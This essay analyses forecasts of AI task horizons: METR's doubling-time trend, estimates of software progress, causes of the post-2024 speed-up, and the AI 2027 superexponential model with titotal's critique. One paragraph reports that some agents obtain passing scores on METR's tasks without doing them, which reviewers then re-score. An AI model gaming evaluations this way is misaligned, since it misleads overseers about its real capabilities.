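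Tadepalli's measure is less closely related to task horizons. It tracks how quickly AI comes to need less computing power for tasks it can already do. On GPQA, the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score falls at a continuous rate of 1.17 a year, or about 3.2-fold. Pooling this with three estimates from training gives 0.92, or 2.5-fold. His model treats longer horizons separately, as new capability. Using less computing power for the same work does not by itself extend the longest task an agent can complete.

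### Catching up with an existing model

The highest published rates instead measure how quickly other developers can use less compute to match a level that a model has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, covers 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

The method uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, MIRI identified the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them over time. The compute needed to reach a score falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 200-fold.

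The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band with far less, a difference too large to come from a week of improvement in training methods. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the results depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection.

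A second objection is that part of the saving in training compute has shifted to inference. MIRI compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher with a tenth of the training compute, a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But it reasons at length before answering and costs more to run than the older one.

Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer that is behind can train on text that a better model has written and already knows that the goal is achievable. The developer of the most capable model has neither advantage, so the catch-up rate is the wrong figure to use in a horizon forecast. If frontier software improved 60-fold a year, METR's trend would require a γ of 0.22, less than half the measured value.

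The next table puts the central estimates into the identity, assuming that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and the horizon doubles every 207 days. The ranges for Ho and colleagues and for Whitfill and colleagues are 95% intervals, those for Epoch AI and MIRI are 80% intervals, and the Rosetta Stone range covers results from different model families.

| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Range | γ that fits the trend | Software share |
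|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pre-training, at GPT-2's level | 2.5× | not given | 0.52 | 40% |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 0.48 | 43% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× | 0.45 | 47% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× | 0.38 | 56% |
| Epoch AI | All of training, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 0.33 | 62% |
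| MIRI | Catch-up | 20× | 2× to 200× | 0.28 | 68% |

The rates differ by a factor of eight, but the software share rises only from 40% to 68% because it depends on the logarithm of the rate. Summaries of the literature often give a single range for these measures. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives threefold to 60-fold a year. The upper end fits the paper's concern that small groups could soon train dangerous models on little hardware. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives twofold to sixfold. With the report's figure of fivefold compute growth, that range implies a software share between 30% and 53%.

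### Whether the gains depend on scale

All of these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. Ho and colleagues checked this in 2024 by letting the relationship between compute and performance steepen over time. The fitted change was tiny, and they judged progress from this steepening negligible.

Gundlach and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their experiments with LSTMs and transformers. They extrapolated a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain came from two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers (352-fold) and a better balance between model size and training data (3.7-fold).

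METR's trend starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it doesn't include the switch to transformers. The researchers also trained an early-style transformer and a modern one, and the modern one's advantage was nearly the same at every size they tested. The evidence for strong scale-dependence among the models on METR's chart is therefore much weaker than the 88% suggests, and consists mainly of the rebalancing of size and data.

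Without the transformer switch, the remaining gains come to about 9.5-fold. The changes behind them mostly date from 2017 to 2023, so this is only about 1.5-fold a year. It leaves out several other improvements that lengthen horizons, for which Gundlach and colleagues cite rough estimates of up to threefold for better data, 1.7-fold for better tokenizers (which split text into the units a model reads) and tenfold for reasoning. Multiplying everything gives about 480-fold, or 2.8-fold a year over six years. This count is crude, because it is too high where improvements overlap and too low where it omits other post-training gains and better scaffolds. Still, it shows that known improvements can account for something close to 3.5-fold a year without many undiscovered ones.

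Scale-dependence also changes what the 3.5-fold figure means. If a method saves more compute at larger scale, the larger Llama and Qwen models already benefit from it, so the measured γ includes that gain. The calculation therefore counts the gain as compute, and the software rate includes only what new methods add at a given scale. This split is valid as long as older models had a similar γ. If newer methods make better use of compute, a γ measured on models from 2024 overstates what compute contributed in earlier years and understates what software contributed. The Llama generations don't show this pattern, since k was lowest for the newest one, but the Rosetta Stone paper had too little data to test scale-dependence properly.

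The 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues report could also be too low for frontier models, because it measures savings in the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance, which is small by current standards. They list the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns that company data could help resolve, along with how those companies divide research spending between staff, data and computing power. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model about whether AI research can accelerate on its own, compared with only 1% for knowing the software share of horizon growth.

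## Why the trend steepened after 2024

The figure of 3.5-fold software progress a year comes from METR's original trend, which ended in early 2025. Horizons have grown faster than that trend among models released since 2023. The same calculation with the newer growth rates gives software progress of more than 20-fold a year, or even 130-fold. These estimates are so large that at least one input to the calculation has probably changed.

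### The faster fits

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The trend since 2019 had a doubling time of 196 days on both suites, though METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. But for models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one (95% interval 107 to 161 days). For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

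In March METR corrected an error in how it fitted the success curves. The old procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The correction barely affects the slope of the trend. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double about eight times in two years, and a 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. Even if the whole cut fell on the newest models, the doubling time would rise only to about 93 days.

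Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly near four months. Akimov, who writes the personal newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded a doubling time of 122.6 days since 2023 on METR's dashboard in February, after METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 but before the correction. Newsroom America wrongly attributes the four-month figure to METR's original chart, which showed seven months.

The choice of slope moves forecasts by years. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the horizon reaches one work-month at the end of 2029 with a seven-month doubling time and at the end of 2027 with a four-month doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, compared the two slopes in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With his other settings fixed, the model gave an automated coder, an AI that can replace a lab's whole coding staff, in 2034 under a purely exponential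 trend and in 2030 under a four-month doubling time.

### What the faster trend implies about software

The next table repeats the hidden-rate calculation for each fit, with γ at 0.454 and training compute growing 4.2-fold a year, as in the original estimate.

| Fit | Doubling time | Horizon growth per year | Implied software progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trend, from 2019 | 207 days | 3.4× | 3.5× |
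| Since 2023, old suite | 165 days | 4.6× | 7× |
| Since 2023, new suite | 131 days | 6.9× | 17× |
| Four months | 122 days | 8× | 23× |
| Since 2024, old suite | 109 days | 10× | 40× |
| Since 2024, new suite | 89 days | 17× | 130× |

Small changes in the doubling time produce large changes in the software rate, because the calculation divides growth by γ and then takes an exponential. Akimov also fitted a line to only the latest six months of data and got a doubling time of 45.5 days. That would require software to improve about 50,000-fold a year, which is implausible and suggests that six months of data is too little for a reliable fit.

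Faster growth in training compute alone can't explain the change. If software kept improving 3.5-fold a year and γ stayed the same, a four-month doubling time would require training compute to grow about 28-fold a year, but estimates put its growth at four- to fivefold. Undisclosed compute could make those estimates too low, but probably not by that much.

A higher γ is more plausible. At the usual rates of software and compute progress, a four-month doubling time would require a γ of 0.77, and an 89-day doubling time would require 1.06. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ using models from 2024, before developers had trained models heavily to act as agents, so their estimate may be too low for later models.

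Software could also have improved much faster for a while. Over two years, a four-month doubling time requires about 44 times the software gains that 3.5-fold annual progress would supply, enough for two and a half extra doublings of the horizon. An 89-day doubling time requires about 1,300 times the gains from 3.5-fold progress, enough for nearly five extra doublings. Only some of the proposed causes are large enough to fill gaps of this size.

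### How much comes from the task suite

The tasks account for part of the gap. Replacing the old suite with the new one shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied software rate from 40-fold to 130-fold. Some of that change came from lower estimates for old models. The measured horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite better overall, but the implied software rate depends too much on the choice of tasks to be a measurement of software progress.

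The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, matters too. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes on the new suite, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025. Crossing most of the flat stretch between those dates gave leading models roughly two and a half doublings for little real improvement.

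But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, which is 2.4 doublings at 3.7 months each. Cutting the later figure by the full 20% for the March correction gives a doubling time of 4.3 months. An odd region of the chart therefore can't explain why the horizon kept doubling about every four months after models had left that region.

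### More computing power at inference

If the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, the figure Gundlach and colleagues cite, it lengthened the horizon 2.8-fold at γ = 0.454, or about one and a half doublings. That would account for more than half the gap if the horizon has been doubling every four months, and about a third if it has been doubling every 89 days.

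Greater use of inference would be a one-off gain if developers are close to the most that customers will pay per task. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that it has driven most of the recent progress, which would mean that growth soon returns to its pre-2024 rate. Redwood Research argues that most of that progress does not come from unsustainable inference scaling, which suggests that the faster growth may last longer.

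Models that answer without written reasoning provide some evidence that inference isn't the main cause. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by making it answer at once, and found that its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra was close to the limit of what the task set could measure. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A model that improves this much without extra thinking time must have gained something in training. But Astra dates from September 2026, so the result doesn't rule out a large contribution from reasoning in 2024 and 2025, when the trend first steepened.

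### Reinforcement learning on agent tasks

Developers began to scale up reinforcement learning (RL) sharply in 2024. Kokotajlo considers this a very plausible explanation of the speed-up, which he expects to be temporary because of how RL fits into a compute budget.

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 unit for RL. Raising RL tenfold, to 10 units, increases the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase, to 100 units, raises the total by 82%. A third, to 1,000 units, multiplies it by 5.5. With total training compute growing about fourfold a year, the developer can take the first two steps quickly, but the third takes more than a year. While RL uses little compute, the horizon grows fast and total compute hardly changes, so the calculation attributes nearly all of the gain to software progress. Once RL uses most of the budget, RL compute can grow no faster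 than the budget.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo therefore expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average "starting about now", or whenever RL became the majority of training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The LessWrong analysis that put horizon growth at tenfold a year predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Even after that return, two years at three and a half months per doubling would have left models with horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, a gain equal to two years of progress at the old rate.

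RL might instead have changed the trend permanently. If compute spent on RL lengthens horizons more than compute spent on pre-training, γ has risen and will stay high after RL takes up most of the budget. With γ at 0.77, the horizon would keep doubling every four months without any unusual software progress. If the effect of RL was a one-off, the doubling time would return to 207 days. After two years the two forecasts would differ by a factor of about 5.5, which would be easy to see if anyone can still measure the horizon.

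The skills AI has gained fit an explanation based on RL. RL works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding, mathematics and METR's own suite. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new evaluations, which requires judgment, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. This pattern suggests that RL lengthened horizons on checkable tasks more than it improved AI in general. It doesn't show whether the gain will continue, since developers may keep finding new tasks that a program can check.

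### Faster research and superexponential growth

AI systems may have helped developers improve later systems. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

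METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so the estimate concerns a second acceleration on top of the first. It is hard to see how the best models of early 2024, which had horizons of a few minutes, could have sped up research enough to steepen the trend that year. According to Infobae, METR thinks growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, whereas Kokotajlo, who forecasts a reversion, treats much of the same period as unusually fast.

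Another possibility is that the horizon grows superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last, and that the steepening is the early part of that curve. Kokotajlo thought this plausible but not likely. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at about the same time, even though there is no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth on those. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizon data much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

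Some forecasters see a hint of such a rise in the success curves, whose slopes seem to have steepened from one model to the next. If AI success falls off with task length no faster than human success does, people may not keep an advantage at any length. But *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* acknowledges that the slope trend is noisy and became statistically significant across companies only with Opus 4.5. METR later compared several ways of fitting the curves by how well each predicted results on held-out task families. A single slope for all models did best, which suggests that much of the difference between models' slopes is noise.

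Cotra suggests on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that superexponential growth in the time horizon could come from the unit of measurement. Six people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If an agent can reliably do 80-hour tasks, it might complete much longer projects by splitting them up. The horizon counts the hours one person would need working alone, so it would rise sharply even though each part was no harder. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

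### Why the 2026 data do not decide it

The explanations lead to different predictions for 2026, when METR's suite was running out of hard tasks. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded version as nearly saturated. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours.

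When few hard tasks remain, a model's estimated horizon depends on its results in the rest of the suite. METR's formula predicts that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point toward longer tasks. METR checked this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones.

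The choice of tasks had a larger effect. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Measured from there, the higher figure for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of about 65 days, which would support the start of a superexponential rise, while the lower one implies about six months, which would support the expected return to the old trend.

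Task lengths are uncertain as well. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones tend to be too long, so the strongest models' horizons are probably too high. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% and changes little for models before Opus 4.5. That would not undo the steepening since 2024, because even a 40% cut removes less than one doubling out of eight.

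Horizon estimates also depend on how cheating is scored. Some agents get a passing score without doing the task, and METR has reviewers look for such attempts and re-score them. Whether a suspicious success counts as a pass, counts as a failure or is left out makes little difference when a model has dozens of tasks near its horizon. But it could determine the estimate near the top of the suite, where a few problems changed Opus 4.6's horizon by almost five hours.

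Other measures kept rising in 2026, though estimates of the speedup differ. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the scores of the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. On these figures, the slowdown that Kokotajlo and the LessWrong analysis expected had not arrived by October, although both gave it until 2027 to arrive.

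OpenAI's records of its own research work show slower growth. *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under METR's formula, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, these rates imply a 50% horizon that grew from about 55 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months.

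The same calculation gives an 80% horizon that grew only from about 13 minutes to 17, because success improved more on the long tasks than on the short ones. Naam emphasizes this slow growth in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Agents' horizons on this work are far below those on METR's tasks, which strongly supports his claim about the level. Whether growth is slow depends on which success rate a forecaster requires, and the 80% horizon is an extrapolation from tasks of two hours or more down to a quarter of an hour.

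In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have given up measuring horizons by 2027, because each further doubling requires longer tasks and more expensive human timings. METR is still measuring them, and Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that, with these tasks, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Exponential growth through late 2026 counts somewhat against a one-off gain from RL that was already over, but both a lasting change in γ and a slowdown still to come would produce it.

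## Superexponential growth in task horizons

Forecasters who expect superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before, get much earlier dates than those who extend a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. The best-known example of such a forecast is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, in which an AI company has a superhuman coder by March 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. In *Timelines Forecast*, the research behind that date, Lifland put the probability of superexponential growth at 45% and Jurkovic put it at 40% (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025).

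### Three ways the trend could bend upward

In the growth identity, g_H = γ × (g_C + g_A), a rise in any term on the right shortens the doubling time. The elasticity γ might rise as horizons get longer (inherent superexponentiality), so that each further doubling takes a smaller increase in effective compute. AI systems might speed up research, which would raise g_A, the growth rate of software. Developers might also expand their inputs faster than before, raising g_C by buying more chips or g_A by hiring more researchers.

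These changes can look identical on METR's chart. In the 3× world, the horizon's doubling time falls from 207 days to about 104 whether γ doubles from 0.49 to 0.98, software progress speeds up from threefold to 36-fold a year, or compute growth rises from fourfold to 48-fold a year.

Only the rise in γ is a claim about tasks, namely that an AI that can do week-long tasks needs less extra progress to do month-long ones than it needed to get from minutes to hours. The other changes concern software and compute, and would speed up progress on every benchmark. Lifland, for example, expects the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and only task horizons to curve upward, because METR measures them in human working time.

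Several of these changes may happen together. Kwa and colleagues thought it likely that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would steepen the trend even if γ never changed. The *AI 2027* model includes both this effect and a separate chance that γ rises.

### The infinite-horizon argument

The main argument for inherent superexponentiality appears in an appendix by Kwa and colleagues, who make it about AGI in general. It has four premises:

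1. An AGI can complete every task that expert humans can, however long, with a success rate of at least X%.
2. A system whose success rate never falls below X% has an infinite X% horizon.
3. Developers will build an AGI at some finite date, using a finite amount of effective compute.
4. An exponential trend is finite at every date.

If all four premises are true, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential and rise without limit as AGI approaches. The premises don't determine when this faster growth begins. The horizon could double every seven months until shortly before AGI and then rise sharply. Lifland accepts that this is conceivable but thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely, so he expects the faster growth to become noticeable earlier. The timing matters for the forecast because the horizon a superhuman coder needs is finite, and an AI could reach it before the faster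 growth begins.

Premise 1 is also stronger than it looks, because an AI can be better than people at every task length and still have a finite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic point this out in a footnote. METR scores an AI on how often it succeeds, and people fail more often on longer tasks too. By METR's method the people it hired have a 50% horizon of only about 90 minutes. (METR encouraged them to give up on tasks they were unlikely to finish, so this understates what they could do with strong incentives.)

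METR's success formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that people have a horizon of 90 minutes, an AI has a horizon of three hours, and β is 1 for both. The AI's odds of success are then twice those of people at every task length. On a 30-hour task, people succeed about 5% of the time and the AI about 9%. The AI does better than people at every length with a horizon of only three hours, and that horizon could keep doubling at a steady pace for decades without becoming infinite.

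By December 2025 Lifland had become more confident that horizons would become infinite. He explains why in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. He defines success more strictly than METR does, requiring the AI to finish as quickly as a typical programmer at an AI company would and to use no more than a proportionate share of the company's computing power. The AI therefore gets more time and computing power for longer tasks.

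For an AI that plans and corrects itself better than people do, he considers three ways the success rate might change with task length. It might rise, or fall but level off above 80%, and in both cases the 80% horizon is infinite. Or it might drop below 80% at some enormous length, making the horizon finite but very large. He thinks the first two together are substantially more likely than the third.

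A thought experiment supports this. Imagine human coders working 100 times as fast, so that in the time allowed for a task each can make 100 separate attempts. If an ordinary coder succeeds with probability p, at least one of the attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^100

This is above 80% whenever p is more than about 1.6%. With a millionfold speed-up, that threshold falls to about 1.6 in a million. Almost any task that people ever complete would then be within reach, whatever its length.

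The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the coder can tell which one worked. Both assumptions are doubtful for long projects. A coder who misunderstands what a customer wants may make the same mistake 100 times, and many months-long projects have no test that shows whether they succeeded. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents struggled most where they had no clear feedback.

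The result also depends on measuring task length in human time. Lifland's infinite horizon means only that an AI could do everything people can do. It seems absurd to some forecasters because they think of the horizon as a measure of intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps a task takes, and some tasks will always be too hard for any system.

He also gives a version of the argument for a finite but huge horizon. Suppose a superintelligent AI would have a horizon of a million working years, and another method, such as extrapolating revenue, gives the effective compute needed to build it. An exponential that fits past data may not reach a million years by the time that much effective compute is available. On METR's 207-day trend, growing from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes to a million working years takes about 33 doublings, or nearly 19 years. Anyone who expects superintelligence much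 sooner must expect horizons to grow faster than METR's original trend. But this argument relies on the other method's date, so it isn't independent evidence that superintelligence will come soon.

### Whether longer tasks are easier to reach

Lifland and Jurkovic also argue from human experience. For people, the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month projects seems smaller than the gap between one-day and two-day projects. If the same is true for AI, each doubling of the horizon should take less progress than the last.

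Lifland's later explanation is that short and long tasks depend on different skills. A two-minute task mostly tests specialised knowledge, such as knowing a command. A project that takes months also requires planning, dividing the work into parts, choosing promising directions, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A person repeats this process for the whole project, each part, and the parts of each part. These skills carry over between long projects much more than knowledge of one programming tool carries over to the next, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once. Cotra's suggestion about splitting long projects into parts leads to the same conclusion.

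The weakest premise is that what is true of people is also true of AI. Lifland and Jurkovic say this is unclear, since AI systems have so far relied more on knowledge, relative to general reasoning, than people have. A person who can run a one-month project can draw on years of relevant experience when taking on a two-month project. A model has to get the equivalent from training, and records of complete long projects are scarcer than examples of short tasks. If developers have to train a model heavily on tasks of each new length, doublings could become harder instead of easier.

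Lifland tested his intuition by estimating how much progress different increases in task horizon would take, without first checking what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of going from one hour to four hours with going from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less progress than the last. His comparison of going from one week to four weeks with going from one year to four years implied about 30% less per doubling. On these estimates, growth is only slightly superexponential until horizons reach weeks or months, and much more so after that. He does not consider this strong evidence but thinks there is little else to go on.

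### The 10% rule

To turn these arguments into a date, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that if growth is superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their initial doubling time was 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven-month trend since 2019 and faster trends measured over shorter periods.

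The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. With T for the first doubling time and d for the ratio between successive doublings (here 0.9), n doublings take

T × (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = T × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

As n grows, d^n shrinks to zero, so the total can never exceed T / (1 − d). Here that is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. However many doublings remain, all of them finish within 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at that point. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon after t months:

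H = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

The exponent, 6.58, is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9.

The forecast then needs a threshold. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to do real projects that take the best engineers about six months. He raised this to ten work-years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work such as poor feedback, and METR timed people who started without context. Going from 15 minutes to ten work-years of 2,000 hours each takes 16.3 doublings. Under the 10% rule these take about 37 months, and the last takes less than a month. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling they take 73 months. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 work-months needs only 9.9 doublings, which take 29 months under the rule and 45 months at a constant pace.

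The 10% rule makes the forecast date much less sensitive to the threshold. Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold runs from one work-month to 1,200 work-years. Moving from the low end to the high end delays the date by 62 months with exponential growth (from 42 months to 104), but by 13 months with the 10% rule (from 28 to 41).

Lifland and Jurkovic also put a 10% probability on each doubling taking 10% longer than the last. Task horizons would then take about 14 years to reach ten work-years. These figures leave out AI's speed-up of research, which the full model adds to every case, and adjustments of a few months for cost, speed and unreleased models. With both included and the three growth patterns combined, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

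### What the data can show

An exponential fitted METR's early data much better than a hyperbola did, with an R² of at least 0.96. But Kwa and colleagues had only 12 leading models, so they did not trust curves with more parameters, which would probably fit noise. They add that a curve that later levels off looks almost exponential early on. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence about whether the trend will eventually speed up or slow down.

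The poor fit of a hyperbola is weaker evidence against the 10% rule than it seems, because a hyperbola accelerates much more sharply. In a simple hyperbola, H = k / (t* − t), H doubles each time the remaining time until t* halves, so each doubling takes 50% less time than the one before, rather than 10% less.

Running the 10% rule backwards tests it against past models. The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later. Projected back six years from 60 minutes, METR's 207-day trend gives about two seconds, the 10% rule with a 4.5-month doubling time in 2025 gives about seven seconds, and a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives a twentieth of a second. The 10% rule therefore fits the past less well than METR's trend, but much better than a constant 4.5-month doubling time. This check ignores any effect of AI on research, which was small in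 those years.

The data since April 2025 do not settle whether growth is superexponential either. Under the 10% rule, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the predicted 80% horizon after 18 months is about 7 hours, compared with 4 hours under constant 4.5-month doublings. That is less than a twofold difference, and METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 12. The predictions will not differ by a factor of ten until about 29 months have passed, in September 2027.

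Early results were similarly unclear. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. That implies a doubling time of about seven months if measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about four months if measured from the publication of the forecast, where the simulation starts. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives both calculations and concludes that the data are not strong evidence for or against superexponential growth. Lifland relies mainly on the conceptual arguments.

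### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast, and the AI Futures Project replied in detail that December. titotal argued that the forecasters gave superexponential growth too much weight, that many different curves fit METR's data about equally well, and that the recent speed-up was probably a blip or a faster exponential.

Another complaint was that the date hardly depends on how capable AI is today. The 45-month limit depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% rule, not on the current horizon. If AI started at one minute instead of 15, it would need about four more doublings, which would add 18 months at a constant pace but only about 3 under the 10% rule. Under that rule, even AI starting at 15 nanoseconds would reach a horizon of ten work-years in just under 45 months.

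This happens because the extra doublings come at the end of the series, where each takes a few weeks. The first doubling always takes 4.5 months in the calculation, whatever the starting horizon. An AI that can barely do a one-second task would therefore improve as fast as one that can do 15-minute tasks, and would speed up in the same way.

Lifland replied that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In his view, how easy a doubling is depends on the horizon an AI has reached, so the doubling time should be 4.5 months at 15 minutes and longer at shorter horizons. This shifts the whole curve later. At one minute, the doubling time would be 6.8 months, and the AI would take 23 months to reach 15 minutes. The table shows how many months an AI needs to reach ten work-years.

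| Starting horizon | Constant 4.5-month doublings | 10% rule, first doubling always 4.5 months | 10% rule, curve moved to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 | 37 |
| 1 minute | 91 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 second | 117 | 42 | 118 |

The reply answers the complaint as a point of logic, and the right-hand column depends on the starting horizon as much as an exponential does. But the forecast is still very sensitive to the two numbers that set the limit, which are the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which each later doubling shortens. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the horizon reaches ten work-years in 51 months instead of 37. At 15% it takes 28 months, and with the original 10% but a seven-month first doubling it takes 57. In their first version, Lifland and Jurkovic gave the 10% no uncertainty, although it was one of the most important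 inputs and they had no measurement to base it on.

The reply also concedes an error in one of the forecast's footnotes, where Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that the trend would look more superexponential if they allowed for the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it. OpenAI reportedly waited seven months with GPT-4, while xAI waited about one month with Grok 3. But if companies used to wait longer, the earlier models were finished earlier than their release dates suggest. The same gains then took more time, so growth was slower than it looks on the chart.

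### How the forecast changed

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after feedback from another critic, Peter Johnson. In the new version, the probability of superexponential growth rises with the horizon instead of being fixed at the start. The trend begins superexponential in 25% of simulations, down from 45%. In many of the others it turns superexponential later, and at long horizons the overall probability is higher than in the first version. Lifland made the change because he thinks the arguments for superexponential growth are stronger at long horizons. Going from 100 to 200 years plausibly takes less progress than going from one hour to two, but it is much less clear that going from one week to two takes less than going from one day to two.

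This change makes the forecast sensitive to today's horizon again. If doublings take a constant 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one work-month, and the 10% rule applies only after that, a 15-minute horizon takes 42 months to reach one work-month and another 23 to reach ten work-years. The total of 65 months is much closer to the exponential forecast (73) than to the original superexponential one (37). Starting from one minute instead adds 18 months, as it does in the exponential forecast.

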